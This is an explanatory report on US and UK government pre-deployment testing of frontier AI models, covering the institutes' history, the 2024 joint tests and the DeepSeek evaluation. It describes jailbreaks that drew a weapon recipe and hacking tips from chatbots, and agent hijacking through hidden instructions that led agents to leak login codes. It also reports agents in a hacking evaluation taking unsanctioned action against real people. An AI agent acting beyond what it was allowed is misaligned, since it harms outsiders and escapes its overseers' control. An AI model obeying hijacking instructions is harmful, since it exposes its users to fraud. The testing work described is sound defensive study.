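# The United States, pre-deployment AI testing and the international network of AI institutes

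## What pre-deployment testing is and who does it

Since 2024, a small US government center has examined some of the most capable American AI models before their public release. The center belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does similar work with a larger budget, often on the same American models. Both need the companies' consent, because no federal statute requires a developer to show an unreleased model to anyone. The US government's attitude now also matters for testers abroad. Who may examine an American AI model before its release, and who decides, has shifted several times, with a change of president, new fears about hacking and, in June 2026, the use of trade law against an AI company.

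The models tested are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Successive versions of OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are the usual examples.

### How a test works

In a pre-deployment test, an outside body evaluates a model's abilities or safeguards before the model's general release. The developer first gives the evaluators access, usually under a testing agreement, a voluntary written arrangement that opens the company's models to a government body for evaluation and research. The evaluators then set the model tasks in fields where expert help could do great damage. The US center concentrates on "demonstrable risks", and its current description of its work, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. UK AISI's founding paper,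 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), had a wider list. It added effects on society, such as manipulation and biased outputs, and loss of control, meaning a model's ability to deceive its operators or copy itself without permission.

Once the tasks are done, the evaluators score the results, compare them with those of earlier or rival models, and report to the developer. In the US, specialists from other agencies may take part, and they give feedback through an interagency group called the TRAINS Taskforce.

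UK AISI and CAISI, as the US center was then called, jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their work shows how such testing is done, though it was not itself a pre-deployment test, since the results came out on July 23, 2026, a week after the model's release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two exercises. In one, the model had to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and completed the attack in one attempt out of ten. The American models most skilled at hacking averaged 28.5 steps. GLM-5.2, previously the best at hacking among models whose weights anyone can download, averaged 11.

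The other exercise used 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The evaluators measured how far the model could get in turning each flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest models reached it in 20 of the 41 cases on average. A score like 17 steps out of 32 means little by itself, but comparing it with other models' scores supports the finding that Kimi K3 was well behind the American leaders and ahead of the best earlier open model.

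For this comparison, the evaluators switched off the American models' safeguards, the refusals, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. If a model refuses to write an attack program, the evaluator doesn't learn whether it could have written one. Users may later find a way around the refusals, so a government that wants to know the worst case needs to measure the underlying ability. According to NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards for this purpose. This makes access more delicate, because the testers are working with something more dangerous than the product the public will get.

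In tests of the safeguards themselves, the protections stay on and the evaluators try to break them. The New York Times' May 2026 report *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes how four UK AISI experts asked a chatbot for instructions for making anthrax. When it refused, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. The institute passes such findings to the company, which tries to fix the weakness and reports back.

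### What a test can establish

Evaluators who extract an anthrax recipe from a model have shown that its safeguards can be broken, but a failed attempt does not show that they are secure, because a more patient attacker or one with better tools might still succeed. Such failures have been rare so far. MLex reported that after UK AISI had tested more than 30 frontier models, every one was still open to jailbreaks, the techniques for overriding a model's protections, although breaking in took the testers 40 times longer than it had with earlier models.

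The problem is more serious for abilities. The British founding paper conceded that evaluations might not find the limits of what a model can do, and promised that the institute would not designate any system as "safe". Test conditions are also artificial. The simulated network in the Kimi K3 test had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its builders had put in a path for the attacker to find. UK AISI and CAISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it a way in. The test offers little evidence about whether the model could attack a well-defended network, such as a bank's.

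Models that act on their own, known as agents, are also difficult to test. In Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, a November 2026 report, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gives the example of an agent that books a flight. Earlier methods checked only whether the final booking was correct, so they could miss a serious mistake along the way. Kapoor says there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents behave in the real world. The tests can also cause harm. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute disclosed that agents in a routine hacking evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

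The people who run these evaluations acknowledge that their methods are still new. In early 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". NIST has announced that the US center is taking comments until February 22, 2027, on draft guidance for measuring "uplift", which is roughly how much more a person can do with a model's help than without it.

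### The US testing center

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), which MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* traces to an executive order by President Joe Biden. The Commerce Department announced the new name on June 3, 2025, under President Donald Trump. The core role stayed much the same, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*.

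The third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), was in use by October 12, 2026. Trump had signed an order on September 29 requiring the executive branch to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". CAISSI tests the same sort of models as CAISI did, but its name could be misunderstood because AI researchers use "superintelligence" for a system that surpasses people at every mental task. Official guidance under the order applies the new term to the same technologies as the old one, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

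The center has not been a regulator under any of these names. It can sign voluntary agreements, run evaluations and help write voluntary standards, but it cannot license a model, delay its release or take it off the market. The Associated Press contrasts this with cars, where a federal agency runs crash tests, publishes the data and sets national safety standards. The center leads only unclassified evaluations, although its newer agreements also support testing in classified settings. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, with a budget of about $10 million a year.

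The center's duties also include representing American interests abroad against what NIST calls "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. This duty is unusual for a testing laboratory, and it gives the center a stake in how other countries treat American models as well as in what those models can do.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain founded its institute as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and it has tested frontier models since then. Its founding paper described it as the first state-backed organisation devoted to the safety of advanced AI. Like its American counterpart, it is not a regulator, and under the founding paper it has no responsibility for release decisions. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced its present name, the AI Security Institute, on February 14, 2025. In a letter to a parliamentary committee ten days later, Kyle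 (2025) explained that "security" better fitted the institute's focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime.

The AI Security Institute says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. In July 2026 the British government announced the institute's move to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. In October ministers promised another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

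The UK's AI Security Institute cannot simply buy access to models, however. Britain has no major AI developer, as The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* points out, so the institute relies on voluntary agreements with American companies. This arrangement worked smoothly for some time. The institute lists a joint pre-deployment test of OpenAI's o1 model with its US counterpart as early as December 2024, and both bodies belong to an international network of government AI institutes. The weakness of the arrangement became clear in September 2026, when the press reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until a US review was complete.

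### The legal tools

Much in the later disputes turns on what kind of legal instrument a government is using, since some bind companies and others do not.

Congress can impose duties on companies by passing a statute, which stays in force until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down. Congress has not enacted a statute requiring pre-deployment evaluation of certain models, although bills to do so exist. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites one from 2025. The testing center also has no statute protecting it. In July 2026, MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* noted that Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had called for a law making the center a permanent unit of NIST.

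An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. It needs no vote, and the next president can undo it with a signature. Biden signed order 14110, on safe and trustworthy AI, on October 30, 2023. Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025, the day he took office, and a follow-up order required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025). Revoking an order does not by itself abolish what grew out of it, and the center survived. There are also limits to the powers an order can create. Trump's order of June 2, 2026, on early government access to certain models, explicitly authorizes no mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

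A developer that dislikes the terms of a voluntary agreement can refuse to sign it. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers stay out. The government can also reopen the terms. MeriTalk reports that it renegotiated the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, announced in August 2024, to match the Trump administration's priorities.

Export controls are much harder for a company to avoid. They legally limit sending goods, software or technical information abroad or to foreign nationals, and sharing controlled information with a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. Governments have long used them for equipment with both civilian and military uses, such as sensors and lasers. Congress has already given the Commerce Department this power by statute, so the department that asks AI companies for voluntary access to their models can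 also forbid them to share those models with foreign nationals. In June 2026 the department temporarily imposed export restrictions affecting Anthropic, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman* (2026).

### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October–November 2023 | Biden signs executive order 14110 on AI; Britain founds its AI Safety Institute |
| August 2024 | US AISI announces testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI |
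| November 2024 | Governments launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes |
| December 18, 2024 | The US and British institutes publish their joint test of OpenAI's o1 |
| January 20, 2025 | Trump rescinds order 14110 |
| June 3, 2025 | The Commerce Department announces that US AISI will become CAISI |
| May 5, 2026 | CAISI announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
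| June 2, 2026 | Trump signs executive order 14409 on voluntary early access to models |
| June 2026 | The Commerce Department temporarily imposes export restrictions affecting Anthropic |
| September 2026 | Press reports describe a White House request to keep new models from British testers |
| October 12, 2026 | Britain's AI minister says UK AISI is testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon |

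## The 2024 testing agreements and the joint US–UK tests

When US AISI signed its first testing agreements in August 2024, the Commerce Department was already collecting mandatory safety reports from AI developers under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden had issued in October 2023. The agreements let government staff test the models themselves rather than rely only on the companies' own accounts.

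### The duty to report

Section 4.2 of the order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to impose a reporting duty on companies developing or intending to develop "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that perform well, or that someone could easily modify to do so, at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. Until the department wrote technical criteria, the duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The threshold measured the amount of computation used in training, which is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model will be.

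Companies had to describe their training activities and how they protected them from attack. They also had to report who held the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its outputs, and how they protected those weights. They had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke a model into dangerous behavior. NIST was to write guidance for such tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any they had run on biological weapons, on finding and exploiting software flaws, on influencing real or virtual events, and on a model's ability to copy itself.

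To make this binding, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which is meant to ensure that American industry can supply the national defense and lets the president demand information from companies, by subpoena if necessary. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department unit that also administers export controls, sent a mandatory survey to AI developers on January 26, 2024. In September it proposed a rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024), that would have made the reports quarterly. Each company would have reported what it had done that quarter and what it planned for the next six months, and answered follow-up questions within 30 days. The bureau promised to keep the answers confidential.

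The Mercatus Center, a policy research center at George Mason University, criticized Biden for basing AI testing and reporting requirements on a Cold War law. The bureau argued that military suppliers would need these models, so the government had to know whether the models were reliable and secure. Calling these "testing" requirements overstates what the order demanded. Companies had to share test results, but until NIST's guidance existed, only from tests they had chosen to run. No company had to let a government evaluator use its model. Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, four months after the bureau had proposed the quarterly reports.

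### What the testing agreements promised

Cooperation between the US and UK governments came first. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, had signed a memorandum of understanding on April 1, 2024. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the two countries' institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluating models, do technical research together and explore staff exchanges. They also planned at least one joint test on a "publicly accessible" model. Two weeks later, in a statement to the UK Parliament published as *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024), Donelan said the institutes were already aligning their scientific methods.

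The memorandum did not entitle either institute to see an unreleased model. It allowed them to share information only within the limits of national law "and contracts", so it did not override a company's contract that barred one institute from passing on what it learned. UK AISI therefore needed the consent of American developers, and by the summer it had obtained Anthropic's. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, as saying that the company had worked with UK AISI on a pre-deployment test of the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out in June 2024. UK AISI had thus tested an unreleased American model before the US institute announced an agreement with Anthropic.

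US AISI announced its own agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, on August 29. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each established a framework for the institute to receive "major new models" before and after their public release. The research was to cover how to evaluate a model's capabilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. US AISI also planned to work closely with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements to the two companies.

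NIST published this summary but not the agreements themselves. The summary does not define a "major" model or set a minimum testing period. It also does not specify whether a company must supply a version without safeguards, or what happens if evaluators find something alarming just before a launch. The value of a pre-deployment test depends heavily on those terms.

The timing may have helped the institute. Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic sign deals with US govt for AI research and testing* (2024) noted that the companies were under regulatory scrutiny and that California legislators might vote that week on a broad AI bill. The companies therefore had some reason to show that they would accept outside testing without a law.

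The agreements reached fewer companies than the reporting duty did, and either company could have refused. But for the models they covered, they were much more useful to an evaluator, who could choose the tasks and watch the model attempt them. The two joint tests of late 2024 also each produced a detailed public technical report, whereas the survey answers stayed confidential.

### How the two institutes worked

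Those tests went beyond what the memorandum had promised, because both models were still unreleased. In most areas, each institute ran its own tests rather than dividing the work, and the two consulted each other on methods and on how to interpret the findings. NIST reported that they also joined Singapore's institute that fall in a trial test of Llama 3.1 405B, a model already open to the public.

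Most tasks used the model as an agent. The evaluators' software sent it a description of the task and a list of tools, such as a command line or a program for taking apart other programs. The model proposed an action, and the software carried it out in an isolated environment and returned the result for the next step. Before the full run, staff tried the setup on practice tasks and read the transcripts to fix faults unrelated to the model's ability.

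Both institutes tested hacking with "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver must break into a system to find a hidden string of characters. US AISI used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from professional-level competitions. The fastest human team took two minutes on the easiest and almost 25 hours on the hardest. UK AISI used 47 challenges, 32 of them private, and asked experts to rate them by the skill they required. The levels included "technical non-expert", such as a software engineer with little security knowledge, and "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience.

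Outsiders can repeat a test that uses public challenges, but a model may have seen the solutions during training. UK AISI checked for this by comparing Claude's scores on public and private tasks, and found slightly lower scores on the private ones. It considered the comparison too uncertain to show whether Claude had seen the solutions, partly because the two sets of tasks differed in other ways.

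Both institutes reported the hacking results mainly as the share of challenges that a model solved at least once in ten attempts. This measure suits hacking because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

The methods differed more in software and AI development. US AISI used nine tasks from the public benchmark MLAgentBench, in which the agent must improve a machine-learning program. A score of 0% means no improvement on a simple starting point, and 100% means matching the best human result. UK AISI assembled a broader set of tasks that included repairing servers, finding information online and interpreting data. More than half of its task types were adapted from the evaluation group METR.

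Only the American biology results are public. UK AISI withheld its biology findings from both reports without giving a reason. US AISI used LAB-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work with a human baseline from PhD-level scientists.

### The test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Anthropic released its upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on October 22, 2024. The joint report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) covers biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards. The institutes compared the model with its June version and with OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o, although not every test included all three.

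The new Claude model was not clearly better at hacking than the models it was compared with. On Cybench it solved 32.5% of the challenges and the best reference model solved 35%, a difference smaller than the measurement error. No model solved any of the 16 challenges that took the fastest human team more than 75 minutes. Of UK AISI's 14 apprentice-level tasks, Claude solved five (36%) and its predecessor solved four (29%).

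UK AISI's staff also worked by hand through some tasks that Claude had failed, giving it hints to find out how much help it needed, which a success rate alone would not have shown. In one task with three security flaws, Claude regularly found two but could not exploit the third, a cryptographic one, even with extra hints. In another, the testers supplied the right strategy and the skeleton of the code, but Claude still failed to write a working attack.

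In biology, Claude did much worse than human experts on questions about cloning procedures, laboratory protocols and scientific figures, and about as well on questions about tables. It did slightly better than the experts on DNA and protein sequences, but only when it could use sequence-analysis software. The experts were allowed such tools too, and people using the model in practice would also have them, so the result with tools is the fairer one.

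The safeguards did badly against jailbreaks. When US AISI put harmful requests to the model directly, 98% of the answers got the lowest score for helpfulness. With each of four jailbreaks, at least half of the answers scored four or five out of five. A non-public version of the same Claude model, which did not refuse requests, graded the answers. Its scores exactly matched those of US AISI staff on 32 of 50 sample answers, so individual scores are rough, but the effect of the jailbreaks was far too large for grading errors to explain.

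UK AISI assessed separately whether the model complied and whether the attack made it less capable. One of its jailbreaks, developed against the June version of Claude, got the new model to comply with 77.8% of requests from a public set of harmful questions on the first try and 97.8% within five tries. The same attack lowered the model's accuracy on difficult science questions only slightly, from 60.6% to 60.1%. In a test of harmful tasks for agents, a simple template raised compliance from 12.9% to 84.4%.

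The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, argued in *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* that the biology and safeguards results raised "alarming questions". The safeguards results support that view, though the institutes noted that earlier research had found similar weaknesses in other models. The biology results support it less well, because the test questions concerned ordinary research tasks and US AISI had not tested the model's knowledge of biological weapons.

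The institutes called their findings preliminary and warned against treating them as a judgment that the model was safe or fit for release. They had designed their agents to work well with the two Claude models, which could put the OpenAI models at a disadvantage. They also had limited time, so they expected the public to find better ways to use the model and break its safeguards.

### The test of o1

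OpenAI released o1, which works through a problem at length before answering, on December 5, 2024. In their report on it, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) covered the same areas except safeguards. They did not explain the omission, but the version they received did not have all the protections planned for the public one, so testing its safeguards would have revealed little about the public version. They compared o1 with o1-preview, GPT-4o and both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

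US AISI drew on more outside experts this time. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped with the hacking tests, and staff from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests. The hacking specialists read transcripts of the model's attempts and commented on how realistic the challenges were.

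On Cybench, o1 solved 45% of the challenges, including every one that a reference model had solved and three cryptography challenges that none of them had. This was the main sign of new ability. In UK AISI's hacking tests o1 scored below the upgraded Claude, at 79% against 90% on non-expert tasks and 36% against 46% on apprentice tasks. (A summary line in the joint report gives o1 46% as well, but the detailed results and NIST's summary both have 36%.)

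| Test | Institute | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best reference model | o1 | Best reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench hacking challenges | US AISI | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking, non-expert level | UK AISI | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Hacking, apprentice level | UK AISI | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| MLAgentBench | US AISI | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | UK AISI | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
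| General reasoning | UK AISI | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The early version of o1 had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. The institutes adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors, but they warned that a version better adapted to tools might do better. These problems may have lowered o1's scores considerably. On a UK AISI task in which some of the tools were deliberately faulty, o1 succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 73% for its predecessor, o1-preview. UK AISI did not attribute the gap to the formatting problems, but concluded that it could not establish the upper limit of o1's hacking ability in the time available.

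The biology test showed how much scores can depend on the way evaluators ask questions. With tools, o1 appeared weaker than human experts on cloning questions, but it matched them when US AISI used its most frequent answer from 20 attempts. US AISI also turned 200 multiple-choice questions about sequences into open questions. Scores generally fell, which suggests that models had benefited from ruling out wrong options. Yet many of the wrong open answers were off by only one, such as 380 where the answer key had 379.

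Scores from the two reports are hard to compare, even for the same model. The upgraded Claude was the subject of the first test and a reference model in the second, so it took most of the tests twice. Its MLAgentBench score fell from 57% to 49%, while its score on apprentice-level hacking rose from 36% to 46%. The institutes had changed parts of the setup, including the number and length of attempts on MLAgentBench. On apprentice-level hacking, o1 scored ten points below Claude, a gap no larger than the change in Claude's own score over a month.

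The numbers are also only of historical interest. The page *o1* from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, ranks o1 first among 86 models at its release. By June 2026, o1 had fallen to 124th of 248.

### What the tests could have changed

The institutes published their reports too late to inform anyone deciding whether to use the models on the day of release. The Claude report came out on November 19, four weeks after the model's release, and the o1 report on December 18, 13 days after. (Epoch AI dates o1's release to December 17, which would make the gap one day.) On December 5, OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) mentioned that both institutes had tested a version of the model, but did not include their results.

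The companies learned more, and earlier. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* confirms that Anthropic received the findings before the model's release, and OpenAI also had the findings on o1 before its release. Either company could have fixed a weakness, added monitoring or postponed its launch, but neither institute could require it to.

Claude's safeguards had the most obvious room for improvement. UK AISI's older jailbreak had worked on the first try against the June model for 98.7% of the public set of harmful questions. The drop to 77.8% was therefore an improvement, but a modest one, because an attacker could try again. Neither joint report records a change that Anthropic or OpenAI made because of the tests, though the companies may have made some privately. The terms of access are also unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies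 had enough time to act on the findings before releasing the models.

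## How the US AI Safety Institute became CAISI in 2025

Donald Trump took office a month after the two institutes published their test of o1. By the middle of 2025 he had revoked Biden's AI order, and his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had renamed US AISI as CAISI and changed its duties. CAISI kept testing models, but its best-known publication that year compared Chinese AI with American AI.

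### Two orders in January

Trump revoked order 14110 on January 20, 2025, in a single line of the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. Its opening paragraphs criticize diversity programs, border policy and climate policy, but give no reason for dropping the AI order. The revocation removed the presidential instruction behind the reporting duty. Trump also told two White House policy councils to review what agencies had already done under the revoked orders and rescind, replace or amend it "as appropriate".

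Three days later Trump signed an order concerned only with AI. The White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) states a policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The word "safe" appears in it only where it cites the title of Biden's revoked order.

Trump told his science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and his national security adviser to review everything agencies had done under order 14110 and identify any actions that might conflict with the new policy. Agency heads would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions as far as the law allowed, and grant exemptions where a full reversal would take time. The advisers also had 180 days to write an action plan for AI.

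Neither order named US AISI, but the review put it at risk because no statute protected it and its work had grown out of Biden's policy. But voluntary testing was easier to reconcile with a policy of dominance than mandatory reporting was. A company that agreed to testing also got free help from government specialists in finding its model's weaknesses.

### The Paris summit

The first international occasion for the new policy was the AI Action Summit in Paris on February 10 and 11, where France hosted about 100 countries. Britain had held the first summit in the series in late 2023 and made safety its main subject. By the Paris summit, the emphasis had moved to innovation and economic growth, as DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) describes, so the United States was not the only country shifting its focus away from safety.

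Vice President JD Vance led the US delegation. It included Lynne Parker and Sriram Krishnan of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, but no technical staff from US AISI, according to three unnamed sources in Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025). The Deccan Herald's version of the story adds that the administration had scrapped plans to send officials from the Commerce Department and the Department of Homeland Security. The institute's absence is therefore weak evidence that the administration was hostile to it in particular. It does show that the administration, then three weeks old, saw no need to have its model testers at the year's main diplomatic meeting on AI.

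Vice President Vance told the audience that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", according to the transcript in The Spectator's *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*. He had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and to warn against excessive regulation, Nover (2025) reports in *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, praised the speech in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* as a rejection of European-style precaution in favor of "permissionless innovation", the idea that developers should not need approval before trying something new.

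The United States did not sign the summit's declaration, and Vance's speech suggests the most likely reason. Nover understood the speech as putting innovation above both regulation and international accords, and a joint statement of principles on AI is such an accord, even if nonbinding.

Vance's speech did not settle the testing center's future, because he argued against rules and US AISI had never had the power to make any. Britain also dropped "safety" from its institute's name three days after the summit, though its government wanted to keep testing models.

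### The old mission and the new one

Lutnick announced the US institute's new name on June 3. The center stayed within NIST and remained a point of contact between the government and AI companies. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that officials had used "censorship and regulations" in the name of national security, and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The complaint fits US AISI poorly, because its agreements and guidance were voluntary. The next day, Paulo Carvao (2025) wrote for the Harvard Kennedy School that the language was "somewhat contradictory", because Lutnick also promised to hold AI systems to national security standards.

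Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) summarized US AISI's former task as understanding and defining the risks of AI and advising on how to reduce them. The table compares what US AISI did in practice with the duties Lutnick gave CAISI.

| Area | US AISI, 2024 | CAISI, from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | Voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators |
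| Risks tested | Hacking, biology, software and AI development, safeguards | "Demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons |
| Other agencies | Specialists in intelligence, cybersecurity, health and homeland security | The Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies |
| Guidance | Advice on evaluating and reducing risks | Guidelines on measuring and improving security; help with voluntary standards |
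| Foreign AI | No part in the two joint reports | Adversaries' abilities, the spread of their models, hidden backdoors and foreign influence |
| Work abroad | Joint tests with Britain and Singapore | Opposing "burdensome" foreign regulation; US dominance of international standards |

The first three rows changed little. CAISI could still sign the same kind of agreement, test for the same main dangers and borrow experts from other agencies. The 2024 joint reports did not cover chemical weapons, but a malicious user might seek help with them, as with biological weapons.

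The guidance row shows a real narrowing of scope. Security work deals with attackers, whether they are breaking into a model or using it to break into something else. Safety also covers harm without an attacker, such as a model pursuing a task in a way its operators did not intend. Lutnick's list leaves out harm without an attacker. It also leaves out the tests of software and AI development that both institutes ran in 2024, which are one way to estimate how far a model could speed up AI research. Lutnick introduced the risks with "such as", so CAISI remained free to study others, but a small center with a written list of priorities will probably work mostly on the risks listed.

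The list also omits the center's earlier practices of testing models before release, which the 2024 agreements provided for, and working jointly with allied institutes. CAISI nevertheless stayed in the international network of institutes, which removed "safety" from its own name that December.

The last two rows list the duties added in June 2025. In addition to measuring how dangerous models were, the center now had to measure how well the United States was doing against its rivals and represent the interests of American companies in disputes over foreign rules.

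### The AI Action Plan

*America's AI Action Plan*, which Trump had ordered in January, was published in July 2025. It called for CAISI to research and publish evaluations of frontier models from China, where the June list had included only a general duty to assess adversaries' systems. It also called for CAISI to evaluate frontier systems for national security risks in partnership with their developers, so testing American models remained government policy.

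The interest in Chinese models stemmed from the release of R1 in January 2025 by DeepSeek, a startup in Hangzhou. R1, which works through problems step by step, performed so well for its cost that it alarmed investors, and the chipmaker Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss of value of any company in US stock market history. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Trump called R1 "a wake-up call" and that David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, cited it as a reason for lighter regulation. R1 was also open-weight, so anyone could download, run and modify it, and a ban on DeepSeek's app would not keep the model out of American products.

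### The DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek's models on September 30, 2025. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) called it the first comprehensive government assessment of DeepSeek against leading American models. All the models were already public, so this was not pre-deployment testing.

The evaluators compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528 and the newer V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. Of the American models, only gpt-oss was open-weight. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, they used 19 benchmarks, some public and some that CAISI had built privately with universities and other agencies. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) explains that the evaluators ran DeepSeek's weights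 on their own machines instead of using the company's online service. The results therefore don't reflect any filters or monitoring that DeepSeek adds to that service.

On ability, the best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in hacking and software engineering. NIST later reprinted the scores beside those of another Chinese model, and a selection gives a more mixed picture than the headline (figures are the percentage of tasks solved):

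| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

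V3.1 scored lower than all three American models on hacking, but higher than Opus 4 in science and mathematics. It also scored higher on everything else in the table than gpt-oss, the American model most like it in how people could use it. Lutnick's summary that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind" is fair for hacking but exaggerated for the rest.

CAISI also disputed DeepSeek's reputation for being cheap. GPT-5-mini performed about as well as V3.1 across 13 benchmarks and cost 35% less on average. According to Ticong, the evaluators counted the cost of whole tasks, including retries and tool use, so a model with a low list price could still be expensive if it needed more attempts.

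The most striking security results concerned agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material, such as an email, that an agent reads while working for someone else. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow these instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models.

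R1-0528 also complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when the evaluators used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI measured resistance to a well-known technique, which American developers had evidently done more to block. A skilled attacker might do much better against either country's models. Less than a year earlier, UK AISI's own jailbreak had worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet far more than 8% of the time.

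Finally, CAISI tested how often the models repeated inaccurate or misleading claims favored by the Chinese Communist Party. DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as the American ones. Ticong reports that V3.1 repeated such claims in 5% of its answers in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models. In English, then, the gap was about twofold.

### Criticism of the evaluation

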